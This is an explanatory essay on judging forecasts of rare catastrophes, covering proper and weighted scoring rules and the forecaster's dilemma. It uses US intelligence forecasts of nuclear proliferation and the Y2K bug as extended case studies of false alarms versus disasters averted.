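Public interest in forecasts peaks after a catastrophe. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) notes that after the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press focused heavily on economists who had predicted it and assumed they were better forecasters in general. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The scientists were eventually acquitted.

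The forecaster's dilemma is that if people look at forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", as Lerch and colleagues put it. In the 20-occasion example, a judge who looked only at the disaster would give a perfect Brier score of 0 to the person who always says 100%, and 0.90 to the one who says 5%.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated cases. Each outcome was the sum of a part that could be known in advance and a larger part that was pure chance. A "perfect" forecaster predicted the knowable part, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to that prediction. Over all cases, the average squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the perfect forecaster.

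The ranking did not reverse when chance played only a small role, because the perfect forecaster then predicted most of the extreme outcomes. Judging forecasters only on disasters is therefore most misleading where disasters are hard to predict.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied claims of having been almost right, found something similar among real experts. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. According to a Long Now Foundation summary of one of his talks (2007), hedgehogs made some of the most surprising correct predictions, including civil war in Yugoslavia and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but they also wrongly predicted a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing countries. Someone who remembered only Yugoslavia and Kuwait would prefer the hedgehogs, although the foxes were more accurate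 overall.

The remedy is to group cases by the probability the forecaster gave rather than by what happened. A judge can take every case given a 10% chance of disaster and check whether disaster followed in about one in ten. Exaggerating doesn't help the forecaster, because the count includes the cases where no disaster followed.

### Giving extremes more weight

Judges may still want disasters to count for more than ordinary days. The obvious method is to multiply the score by a larger number when a disaster happens, but this makes a proper score improper. Suppose a judge multiplies the Brier score by w after a disaster and leaves it alone otherwise. A forecaster who believes the risk is p then expects to do best by stating

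q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With a weight of 100, someone who believes the risk is 5% gets the best expected score by saying 84%. Over the 20 occasions, the weighted score would average 4.51 for a forecaster who says 5% and 0.95 for one who always says 100%. Lerch and colleagues show more generally that forecasters gain by shifting probability towards the outcomes that carry the most weight. Judging only the disasters is the limiting case, in which the best forecast is always 100%.

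Choosing which cases to score creates similar problems. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency with two systems, A and B, for predicting hourly rainfall. The agency will keep B only if it predicts heavy rain better than A.

If the agency scores only the hours when at least 20 mm fell, B's staff can score best by forecasting every hour as if at least 20 mm were certain. If it scores only the hours for which either system forecast at least 20 mm, B's staff can score best by forecasting 20 mm whenever they expect that forecast to beat A's. If the agency lets A's forecasts alone decide which hours count, A's staff can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

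Taggart's solution is to score every hour and split the squared error into two parts, one for rainfall below 20 mm and one for rainfall above it. Each part still rewards an honest forecast of average rainfall. If the forecast is 10 mm and 30 mm falls, the squared error is 400, of which 100 belongs to the heavy-rain part. If the forecast is 30 mm and none falls, the squared error is 900, of which 500 belongs to the heavy-rain part. When the forecast and the actual rainfall are both below 20 mm, the heavy-rain part is zero. Someone who always forecast 30 mm would do well in a storm but add 500 to their heavy-rain error for every dry hour.

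The heavy-rain part measures the regret of people who act only when the forecast passes some level above 20 mm, averaged over those levels. In a test on artificial data, Taggart compared two systems with almost the same overall error and found that one was significantly better at high values and the other at low ones.

Threshold-weighted scores apply the same idea to forecasters who give a probability for every possible amount of rain. The judge takes the forecaster's probability that rainfall would exceed 10 mm, 20 mm, 50 mm and so on, calculates a Brier score for each level, and gives the high levels more weight. Each level has the same weight whether the day turns out dry or wet, so the weighting doesn't reward exaggeration. When Lerch and colleagues applied a score of this kind to their simulated forecasters, with all the weight on the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster scored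 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

Weighted scores are useful when a judge cares more about some errors than others, but they do not make up for having few disasters to study. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues checked how often each score distinguished a correct forecast from a slightly wrong one, and the ordinary logarithmic score did at least as well as the weighted ones. A theorem in statistics helps explain this result. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to the whole record, which is what the logarithmic score measures.

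For a yes-or-no disaster, the judge can weight cost-loss ratios instead. One of the scores that Merkle and Steyvers discuss uses a single ratio. With a ratio of 1%, the penalty is 0.99 if a disaster follows a forecast of 1% or less, and 0.01 if no disaster follows a higher forecast. Over the 20 occasions, a forecaster who always says 0% gets a total penalty of 0.99, while one who always says 5% and one who always says 100% each get 0.19. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes the risk is 5% has the same expected penalty whether they say 5% or 100%.

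Spreading the weight smoothly around 1% makes the score strictly proper, but the score still barely penalizes exaggeration. Under one such version, always forecasting 0% scores about five times as badly as always forecasting 5%, but always forecasting 100% scores less than 1% worse than always forecasting 5%. Anyone who uses a score tailored to catastrophes should also publish an ordinary score to expose exaggeration.

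### "I made the right mistake"

Some forecasters defend a warning that did not come true by saying that it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock often heard this defence during the study behind *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which he collected experts' predictions over almost 20 years. He responded with value adjustments, which treat some errors as less serious than others and so give credit to forecasters who say they "made the right mistake".

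Chadefaux argues for such credit in lecture slides on political forecasting. In the 1980s, overestimating the Soviet Union meant high military spending, while underestimating it might have tempted Soviet leaders to test American resolve. A forecaster might have exaggerated the threat on purpose because underestimating it seemed worse, and an ordinary score would count that choice as poor judgement.

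The obvious objection to weighting the two kinds of error differently is that a judge who is free to choose the weights could discount overestimates enough to excuse almost any alarmist, or discount underestimates enough to excuse almost anyone who dismissed a danger. On the 20 occasions, the forecaster who always says 100% beats the one who says 5% once an overestimate counts for less than one twenty-first as much as an underestimate.

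In Tetlock's study, the hedgehogs were weaker forecasters than the foxes. Every attempt to adjust the scores in the hedgehogs' favour failed to close the gap, according to Collins's book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. This is good evidence that the hedgehogs were not simply being cautious.

Value adjustments work best as a check on forecasts already made, with the same weights for everyone, based on the actual harm from each kind of error. Announcing the adjustments in advance is risky because forecasters may then score better by misstating their beliefs. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast overestimates the risk exactly when the disaster doesn't happen, so a lower penalty for overestimates is another weight that depends on the outcome. If that penalty were halved, a forecaster who believed the risk was 5% would get the best expected score by saying 9.5%.

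The defence also confuses a probability with a decision. Someone who puts the chance of an attack at 5% can say so and still argue for preparing against it. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, favour having analysts estimate the risk and elected officials decide how much false alarms and misses matter.

### Warnings that cannot be scored directly

A forecaster who gives a conditional warning predicts a disaster unless someone acts. Even if the forecaster gives two probabilities, such as 60% without the precaution and 10% with it, only one can be checked against the outcome, because the precaution is either taken or not. Having many similar cases would not fully solve this problem. Governments tend to act when the danger looks greatest, so the cases in which they do nothing are not a fair comparison.

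A warning can prevent the event it predicts, so intelligence analysts sometimes argue that measuring accuracy is pointless. Lehner and colleagues reply that researchers can test how large this "paradox of warning" is. They propose sorting forecasts into those that clearly affected events, those that may have and those that clearly did not, and then comparing the accuracy of the three groups. The people who sort the forecasts should not know what they said.

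Lehner and colleagues saw no sign of the paradox in ten intelligence reports with 144 forecasts that experts could check. The reports had in effect given 34 events an 80% chance, and 28 of those events happened. Most of the reports came from commercial publishers and covered whole countries, so they may have had little effect on events. Urgent warnings to a government that can prevent the disaster could easily show a different pattern.

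Warnings without a date cannot be scored either. Some experts in Tetlock's study asked for more time, saying the long-term trend would prove them right. Collins points out that their ideologies differed so much that only a few could have been right about the long term. A warner can avoid this problem by giving probabilities for several dates, such as 2% by 2030 and 10% by 2050. Readers can then check the 2030 forecast without waiting until 2050.

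Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. In any record that people can read, a forecaster who gave extinction a 0% chance has a perfect score. This reverses the forecaster's dilemma, in which judging forecasts only after disasters makes 100% the best forecast. The logarithmic score sets an infinite penalty for giving a 0% chance to something that then happens, but that doesn't deter forecasters if nobody can ever impose it.

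Even for catastrophes that leave survivors, most of the evidence about forecasting skill comes from more ordinary events. Tetlock and Mellers helped run a team that won a series of forecasting tournaments for US intelligence. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the team's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. But the organisers had chosen questions about events that experts thought were between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues concede that methods which work on such questions may be almost useless for very rare events. They also describe their opponents' argument that finding out who is well calibrated about very rare events could take centuries.

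The writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors see forecasting tournaments as a distraction from preparing for extreme events. Tetlock and colleagues reply that nobody can prepare for every imaginable disaster, and that choosing which to prepare for requires at least a rough judgement of how likely each one is. This is a good reason to estimate the probabilities of catastrophes, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate them well.

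One proposal is to score forecasts of intermediate signs. For instance, small naval clashes in the South China Sea might be early signs of a war between the US and China. These clashes are common enough that forecasts of them can be scored within a few years. A forecaster who is repeatedly surprised by them has a weaker claim to understand the larger danger.

Scoring forecasts of a warning sign doesn't test forecasters' estimates of how likely that sign is to lead to catastrophe. Suppose two forecasters both give a 20% chance of a serious clash. One thinks the risk of war is 5% if there is a clash and 0.5% if there isn't, which makes 1.4% overall. The other thinks both risks are a hundred times smaller, which makes 0.014% overall. They will get the same score on the clash whether or not it happens, even though their estimates of the risk of war are far apart.

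Intermediate signs are most informative when worried and unworried people expect different results. Before the results come in, each side should also say how much a given result would change its estimate of the final risk. The spread of nuclear weapons to another country is a useful intermediate sign because it is serious in itself and US analysts have forecast it for long enough that their record can be scored.

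## Were the forecasts of nuclear proliferation false alarms?

On 21 March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than that. By 1975 only seven countries had built a nuclear explosive, even counting Israel, which has never admitted having one, and India, which described its 1974 test as peaceful. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the US, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

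Kennedy's forecast was a conditional warning. When a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests, he gave his figures with the condition "unless we are successful" (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). The US, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban that summer, though it still allowed underground tests. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, omits the condition and says Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s. But Kennedy's figure of 15 or 20 included the four that already existed, and he mentioned 25 only as the top of a range he thought possible.

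### How one bomb might lead to the next

Many forecasters expected a cascade, in which one country's bomb would prompt its rivals to build their own, and those bombs would alarm other countries. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, finds one of the earliest mentions of such a "chain reaction" in a 1965 report by a US government committee. By 1977 two American analysts, Lewis Dunn and William Overholt, had sketched five possible chains. One ran from India through Pakistan, Iran and the Arab states to Israel, and perhaps on to Brazil and Argentina.

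For each link in such a chain to hold, the rival has to see the new bomb as a threat and conclude that neither its own conventional forces nor a powerful ally will protect it. It then needs the money, materials and engineers to build its own bomb, and it has to finish before anyone stops it. If each link had an even chance of holding, the chain would have a 1 in 32 chance of reaching five more countries. A cascade can keep growing only if each new nuclear state provokes, on average, more than one other state to build a bomb.

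Something like a short chain occurred in Asia. China tested a bomb in 1964, India tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan tested in 1998, days after India had tested again. British intelligence had reported in 1961 that China's nuclear policy would inevitably affect India's decision, according to *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German assessments.

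Egypt is the best counterexample. It began a weapons programme in the 1950s, when it knew little about Israel's programme and had much stronger conventional forces. By the early 1970s it had lost a war to Israel, the Israeli programme was better known, and Egypt had no dependable promise of Soviet protection. Pelopidas points out that Egypt gave up the attempt at this point, even though its reasons for wanting a bomb had grown.

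### Too many suspects, and the wrong dates

Yusuf surveyed about sixty years of forecasts and found that most were too pessimistic and that outside experts were gloomier than the intelligence agencies. Early forecasters focused on which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, listed 12 countries that could produce a few plutonium weapons within five years. Only three of them, France, China and India, ever built nuclear weapons. The British writer Leonard Beaton was fairly optimistic in 1962, but in 1966 he suggested that there could be 32 potential nuclear states by 1995.

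The forecasters had listed every country that eventually built the bomb, but their lists were long, which made misses unlikely and false alarms common. In 1975, for instance, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives. Two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, later did.

The forecast dates were often wrong, sometimes too early and sometimes too late. In August 1949, a US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one five days after the report went out. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts that Leslie Groves, who had directed the US bomb project, had expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years, and that President Truman had thought it would "never" match the American achievement.

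A 1960 estimate correctly put China's first nuclear test between 1962 and 1964, but analysts then predicted a later date because Soviet aid had slowed. They also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium. India first tested later than US analysts had initially predicted, but few people expected it to test again and declare itself a nuclear power in 1998.

A forecast with a deadline can be technically right and still mislead the people who rely on it. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India's first test came five years and four months later. Judged strictly by its deadline, the forecast was correct, but British officials had also expected six months' warning of a test and did not get it.

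### Nearly 80% correct

Miller (2022), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, judged the intelligence agencies more favourably. He collected close to 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that close to 80% of the testable ones were correct. Accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960, then stayed above 80% in the next two sets of estimates.

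Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* gives separate percentages for predictions that a country would seek the bomb and predictions that it would not. From these it is possible to work out the four cells of the usual table:

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 14 | 43 |
| False alarms | 18 | 8 |
| Misses | 4 | 13 |
| All clears | 7 | 92 |
| Hit rate | 78% | 77% |
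| False alarm rate | 72% | 8% |
| False alarm ratio | 56% | 16% |

The hit rate hardly changed, while the false alarm rate fell by almost nine-tenths. The analysts had become better at telling which countries wanted the bomb. If they had only raised their threshold for a warning, they would have missed more of those countries. Judgements that Miller coded as certain also became more reliable, with 43% correct in the 1950s and 94% in the 1960s.

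These figures rest on fewer independent cases than the totals suggest, because the analysts assessed the same countries repeatedly. West Germany and Japan alone account for 40 of the 199 judgements. But the addition of easier countries to the sample does not fully explain the improvement. In the 1950s, analysts wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to seven countries, including Canada, Sweden and Japan, at least twice each. They judged all seven much more accurately in the 1960s.

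Miller thinks the forecasts improved because the analysts learned from their early failures. He also considers other explanations. America's first spy satellites began work in 1959, but they concentrated on places such as China and India, while the forecasts had improved most for US allies. Kennedy gave proliferation a higher priority, but only after accuracy had risen. The analysts had not become vaguer either, since the share of judgements too vague to score was slightly higher in the 1950s. Miller cannot rule out changes among the junior staff who drafted the estimates, because the surviving records cover only the senior board.

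### How both findings can be true

Yusuf and Miller measured different things. Yusuf asked whether forecasters had expected too many nuclear states too soon, and included outside experts, who were the most alarmist. Miller scored only US intelligence, over a single decade, and mostly on its judgments about whether countries wanted the bomb. If a country tried to build a bomb and failed, a forecaster who had predicted a new nuclear state would be wrong, but an analyst who had said the country was trying would be right.

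About half of the testable judgements in Miller's average were correct predictions that nothing would happen. He left out another 54 judgements because they used words such as "could" or "might" and so cannot be marked right or wrong. Yet many of the forecasts in Yusuf's survey looked alarming because they listed countries that could build a bomb.

In February 1963 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, sent him a memorandum naming eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within about ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually did. McNamara also rated how much each country wanted the bomb, and rated only China, Israel and West Germany moderate or higher. Kennedy's public forecast a month later did not distinguish between willing and unwilling countries. Yusuf thinks this omission made outside experts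 more fearful.

### Forecasting 25 years ahead

Philip Tetlock's long study of expert judgement included questions about proliferation. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Each time, the forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power. Three countries did so by 2022: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

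Specialists in nuclear weapons or proliferation did better than other well-educated forecasters. When specialists put the probability of an event above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), compared with 45% for the others (37 of 83). Tetlock and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but in this report it is the false alarm ratio. Their counts also imply that the specialists gave more than even odds to 74% of the events that happened, and the others to only 41%. Both groups had a false alarm rate of about 2%.

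Specialists have a motive to exaggerate the danger they study, and Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to do so. Specialists and non-specialists both overestimated the risk of proliferation on average, but specialists overestimated it less. On a second set of questions, about which national borders would change, specialists had no advantage.

The sample was small, with four proliferation specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and every hit came from the same three countries. The forecasters worked quickly and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought a risk was 3% had to write zero. Tetlock and colleagues found that if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, which they considered the most plausible alternative history, the specialists' lead would have been slightly larger.

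### Did the agencies exaggerate or underestimate?

Researchers who study individual weapons programmes disagree about which error is more common. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of work that the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014, examined US intelligence on 16 countries thought to have sought the bomb. It concluded that overestimates of their progress were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. In *Weapons grade*, a later account of the research, Koch says that nine of the 16 programmes were overestimated, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery mainly blames policy, arguing that US warnings about North Korea grew more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened.

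Alex Bollfrass, who searched American, British and German archives, reports nearly the opposite on the website Good Authority. By his count, US and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, and underestimates since the 1960s had been ten times as common as overestimates. He considers the mistaken US estimate of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war a major exception.

Part of the conflict probably arises because Montgomery's figure gives one verdict for each country, while Bollfrass counted individual estimates. A few badly exaggerated reports can decide the verdict on a country's programme even if dozens of routine reports on it were accurate. It is also easy to miss from the percentages how few of the estimates Bollfrass counted were wrong. If 95 of every 100 estimates were right, a ratio of ten to one would mean between four and five underestimates and less than one overestimate.

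In the two cases covered by *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, India and Argentina, the agencies habitually inflated the risk only when they expected an arms race. If the same was true elsewhere, belief in a cascade itself led to false alarms, because analysts who held it expected every threatened country to want a bomb.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

Pelopidas and two other political scientists, John Mueller and Jacques Hymans, think forecasters overstated the danger from the start. They argue that most governments never wanted nuclear weapons, and that many of those that did could not complete their programs. By Pelopidas's most pessimistic count, 39 states have engaged in nuclear activities with some possible military purpose. Ten of them built or acquired a bomb, and 28 gave up. Ability was a poor guide to intention, since more countries stopped after acquiring a research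 reactor than before.

The opposing view is that governments prevented much of the spread, partly because the forecasts had frightened them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly all countries without nuclear weapons eventually promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Fear of an Indian bomb was one of the main reasons the US wanted the treaty. The US also promised to defend its allies so that they would not need their own bombs, and threatened to cut off aid or trade if a country tried to build one. Nicholas Miller, the researcher who scored the intelligence estimates, considers US policy after 1980 a great success in restraining proliferation, according to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*.

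Comparing countries that had an ally's protection with those that did not gives mixed results. Britain and France built bombs despite American protection. Libya and South Africa gave up their programmes without any such guarantee, and Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral, also never built a bomb. A guarantee was therefore neither necessary for a country to give up nuclear weapons nor always sufficient, but guarantees may still have influenced countries such as West Germany and Japan, which had the means to build a bomb and dangerous neighbours.

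The timing is evidence against giving the treaty most of the credit. All of Miller's assessments predate it, and by 1960 analysts were already predicting, mostly correctly, that the countries they studied would abstain from nuclear weapons. However, those predictions usually covered ten years, so some came true partly after the treaty was in place. The test ban Kennedy hoped for probably did little by itself. In 1964 US analysts judged that the partial ban posed no significant technical problem for a country that wanted only a small arsenal.

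The strongest evidence that proliferation was averted comes from individual countries. In the 1960s, US analysts correctly predicted that West Germany would consider a bomb if it lost faith in American protection, but would hold back for fear of the Soviet reaction and opposition at home. From 1963 they also cited the likely response of its allies, especially the US, as a reason for restraint. South Korea and Taiwan, which also depended on American support, went further and started working towards a weapon, but stopped under American pressure.

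Sanctions are harder to judge, because the threat of them works best when it stops a country from ever starting a programme, which leaves nothing to record. The visible cases are mostly countries that went ahead anyway, such as Pakistan and North Korea, so a simple count of successes and failures understates their effect. Miller has also argued that civilian nuclear power, which most forecasters treated as a step towards the bomb, can make a country less likely to seek one. A reactor programme makes secret weapons work easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

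Kennedy's figure for 1975 was too high, even with a generous allowance for the effect of policy. Three of the eight countries on McNamara's list had built a nuclear explosive by then. If only pressure and guarantees had stopped the other five, the total without those policies would have been 12. To reach even 15, three more countries would have had to build bombs, and McNamara had not thought any others likely enough to name. Warnings about Canada, Sweden or Switzerland look mostly like false alarms, while those about West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan much more plausibly described disasters that policy averted.

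### What the alarm cost

If the warnings helped to produce the treaty and its inspections, they were probably worth many false alarms. Inspections are cheap compared with a nuclear war, and they reassure a country's neighbours even when it has no interest in the bomb. Bollfrass found that stricter inspections also tended to improve intelligence. Analysts could also learn from which commitments a government refused to make.

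Other responses were more expensive. In 1957 US intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union might deploy up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the actual number was four. Yusuf includes this estimate with the proliferation forecasts, although it concerned an existing nuclear power. He argues that such estimates encouraged arms control but also gave the US a reason to build a far larger arsenal than it needed to deter an attack.

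Pelopidas is more concerned about how the alarm narrowed the choices that governments considered. If the spread of nuclear weapons is a law of history, the most anyone can do is slow it. The CIA came close to this view in its 1975 study, which suggested that the realistic aim was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". He also thinks the belief made preventive attacks seem reasonable and good news hard to accept. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its six bombs, and US intelligence remained suspicious long after international inspectors had finished their work.

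These effects are hard to measure because nobody knows what governments would have done with better forecasts. The clearest large harm is the war in Iraq, which followed from a specific mistaken claim about one country's weapons, not from a general forecast like Kennedy's. A vague warning that many countries may build the bomb can support a treaty that applies to everyone, but it doesn't justify attacking a particular country.

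### Warnings of a new cascade

When Pelopidas wrote in 2011, forecasters were still predicting that North Korea and Iran would set off a new wave of proliferation, starting with Japan, Egypt and Turkey and spreading to countries such as Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Brazil. None of these six countries has built a bomb.

In 2025 fears of proliferation revived in three regions. Israel and the US bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June, which set back the programme but may have strengthened the argument in Tehran that only a bomb would prevent another attack. Saudi Arabia's crown prince had said in 2018 that if Iran got a nuclear weapon, his country would get one too. In Europe, doubts about American protection led Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, to tell parliament in March 2025 that Poland should explore options involving nuclear weapons. President Emmanuel Macron, meanwhile, opened a debate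 about extending France's deterrent to its allies. In South Korea, which faces a nuclear-armed North, polls have for years found majority support for a national bomb.

In the long-range forecasting study, about 12% of the candidates on its two lists became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, which gives a rough base rate for judging such warnings. If eight countries now each had a 12% chance, and their decisions were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one new nuclear state within 25 years but only about a 1% chance of four or more. Someone who predicts a cascade assumes the decisions are linked, and so needs evidence that one country getting the bomb would greatly raise the chance of another doing so. The Asian chain is some evidence of this, but Egypt's decision is evidence against it.

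That base rate comes from a period when America's allies could generally rely on its protection. If they no longer can, it is a weaker guide, and forecasts depend more on the old dispute about why the cascade never came. Those who credit alliances should expect South Korea or Poland to move towards a bomb as American protection weakens, while those who think few countries ever wanted one should expect much less change. Whether such countries work on enrichment or reprocessing, or refuse to admit inspectors, would show which side was right years before any test.

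## Was Y2K a false alarm or a disaster averted?

The Y2K bug was a real fault in a huge number of computer programs, and repairing it probably prevented serious disruption at banks, benefit offices and other large organisations. But a general collapse was never likely, and much of the money spent checking small firms and simple equipment was probably wasted. Y2K therefore included both averted disasters and false alarms, and we cannot tell from the quiet New Year of 2000 alone which warnings were justified.

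### How two missing digits could stop a program

Computer memory was once so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits, with 98 standing for 1998. The year 2000 would become 00, which a program could treat as 1900. For a loan made in 1997 and due in 2001, it might subtract 97 from 1 and get a term of minus 96 years. Some programs would then stop, but others would carry on with the wrong figure, which could be worse because they might pass it to other systems before anyone noticed.

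Y2K failures could start well before 2000. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson recalls working in 1986 for a bank that was installing a new accounts package with two-digit years. His manager warned that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the millennium, then 90-day deposits, and finally current accounts. The bank went ahead anyway and later spent a fortune on repairs.

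Programmers could rewrite a system to store years as four digits. Where memory was short, according to The Conversation, they could program it to treat 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and the remaining numbers as 1951 to 1999. These changes were usually simple. Most of the cost came from finding the dates among millions of lines of code and testing the result, according to *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a study for the US Commerce Department (Brown and Campbell, 1999). Embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and traffic lights, were harder to deal with because nobody knew how many relied on the date.

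### Who warned, and of what

The American programmer Robert Bemer warned about two-digit years in 1971 and, according to Time, met only derision. In 1977 Peter de Jager, a young Canadian computer operator at IBM, told his manager that a banking system would not work in 2000, and the manager laughed. By 1993 de Jager was comparing the industry to a driver about to crash. *You've got to be Kidding!* (de Jager, 1997) described a world with no air traffic, no lights and no deliveries, but this warning began "Unless they are fixed", which made it conditional, like Kennedy's forecast of nuclear proliferation.

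Governments took up the warning in the late 1990s. In March 1998 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, said in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* that some of the government's most important systems would clearly not be ready in time. That July, Anderson told colleagues that Britain had perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours. He gave 15% to lesser disruption at home, 60% to damage caused by failures abroad and 20% to no measurable economic damage.

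By the end of 1999, official forecasts for the US had become much less alarming. Brown and Campbell expected no more than a brief effect on economic growth, and President Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* (1999). Both forecasts were right, but critics who compare the outcome only with the most alarming predictions of 1997 and 1998 leave them out.

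Forecasts for other countries stayed gloomier. In November 1999 the British campaign body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. The economist John Quiggin, a sceptic at the time, cites this advice in *The Y2K scare*, his critique of the whole effort (Quiggin, 2005).

### What it cost and what failed

Nobody knows how much the world spent. Most of these estimates come from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of a US congressional inquiry:

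| Source of estimate | United States (USD) | World (USD) |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | about 100 billion | – |
| International Data Corporation, market researchers | 134 billion | 320 billion |
| Gartner Group, technology consultants | 150–225 billion | – |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | – | 500 billion |

The Commerce Department's figure comes from Brown and Campbell, who call the total "difficult to estimate". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gives it as USD 114 billion for 1995 to 2001. Organisations had no agreed way of counting costs. Many multiplied their lines of code by a standard price, often a dollar a line, and some included new computers they would soon have bought anyway. Quiggin suspects Australia's official total of 12 billion Australian dollars was too high, because the federal government's own programme cost only 544 million.

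On 1 January 2000 a US military intelligence satellite system failed at its ground station, and about 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Payments of USD 50 million from Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, arrived a day late. The Senate committee also lists a boiler pump failure that left 8,900 people in Russia without heat. It could not verify every incident or confirm that Y2K caused each one. The repairs caused some faults. A telephone company in Milwaukee had to reprint part of its directory because its Y2K update had filled the government listings with errors.

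Later that month, Y2K managers from governments and large companies met to compare experiences. Umpleby (2001) reports in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that about 80% of the known failures were insignificant, 16% briefly interrupted a service and 4% interrupted one significantly. Companies had little reason to publicise failures they could quietly fix, so the true number of failures was probably much higher.

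### What would have happened without the repairs?

The benefit of the repairs is the difference between the damage that occurred and the damage that would have occurred without them, but only the actual damage can be observed. Suppose a dangerous bug would have caused a disaster in half of all countries that ignored it but in only 2% of those that made repairs. A country that made repairs would then have had a 98% chance of a quiet New Year, compared with 100% if the bug was harmless, so its quiet New Year is almost no evidence of whether the bug was dangerous.

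A quiet New Year in a country that ignored the bug would be twice as likely if the bug was harmless as if it was dangerous. Quiet New Years in five such countries would favour the sceptics' view by 32 to 1, if the outcomes were independent. Comparisons with countries and firms that did little are therefore the sceptics' best evidence, provided that these really went without repairs and were otherwise similar to those that prepared.

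Italy is Quiggin's main example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and the country repaired only critical systems, yet it had little trouble. Sceptics also point to Russia and South Korea. Anderson had noticed that Korean companies were doing nothing while British firms with similar equipment spent hundreds of millions of pounds, and concluded they could not both be right.

Defenders of the spending reply that less prepared countries depended less on computers. This explains Paraguay well, where the water and electricity systems were largely manual, according to the magazine explainer *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* It is a much weaker explanation for Italy or South Korea. Quiggin adds that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, since old programs were the most likely to contain the fault.

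The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations, compared spending in 50 countries after adjusting for how many automated systems each had. Its index ran from USD 318 in Sweden to USD 2 in Bulgaria, a ratio of 159 to 1, so dependence on computers can't explain the whole difference. Some of it is explained by falling prices, since experts in 1996 put the cost of repairs at one or two dollars per line of code, but automated tools later cut this to a few cents. If the cost fell from one dollar to three cents, a country that started late could do the same work for about a thirtieth of the price.

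Countries that did little also benefited from other people's work. The control systems that worried engineers most, used in power networks, pipelines and chemical plants, came from only six to eight manufacturers, so one manufacturer's patch could protect customers in many countries. Umpleby also found that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities before the government became involved. When Italy's Y2K coordinator began checking with the utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem.

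Quiggin has two replies. If engineers really had to check vast numbers of devices one by one, borrowed knowledge should not have helped so much. And if waiting for other countries' solutions worked for Italy, Australia could have waited too. The second reply is a strong argument that Australia should have waited, but it doesn't show that the bug was harmless, because if every country had waited, there would have been no solutions to borrow.

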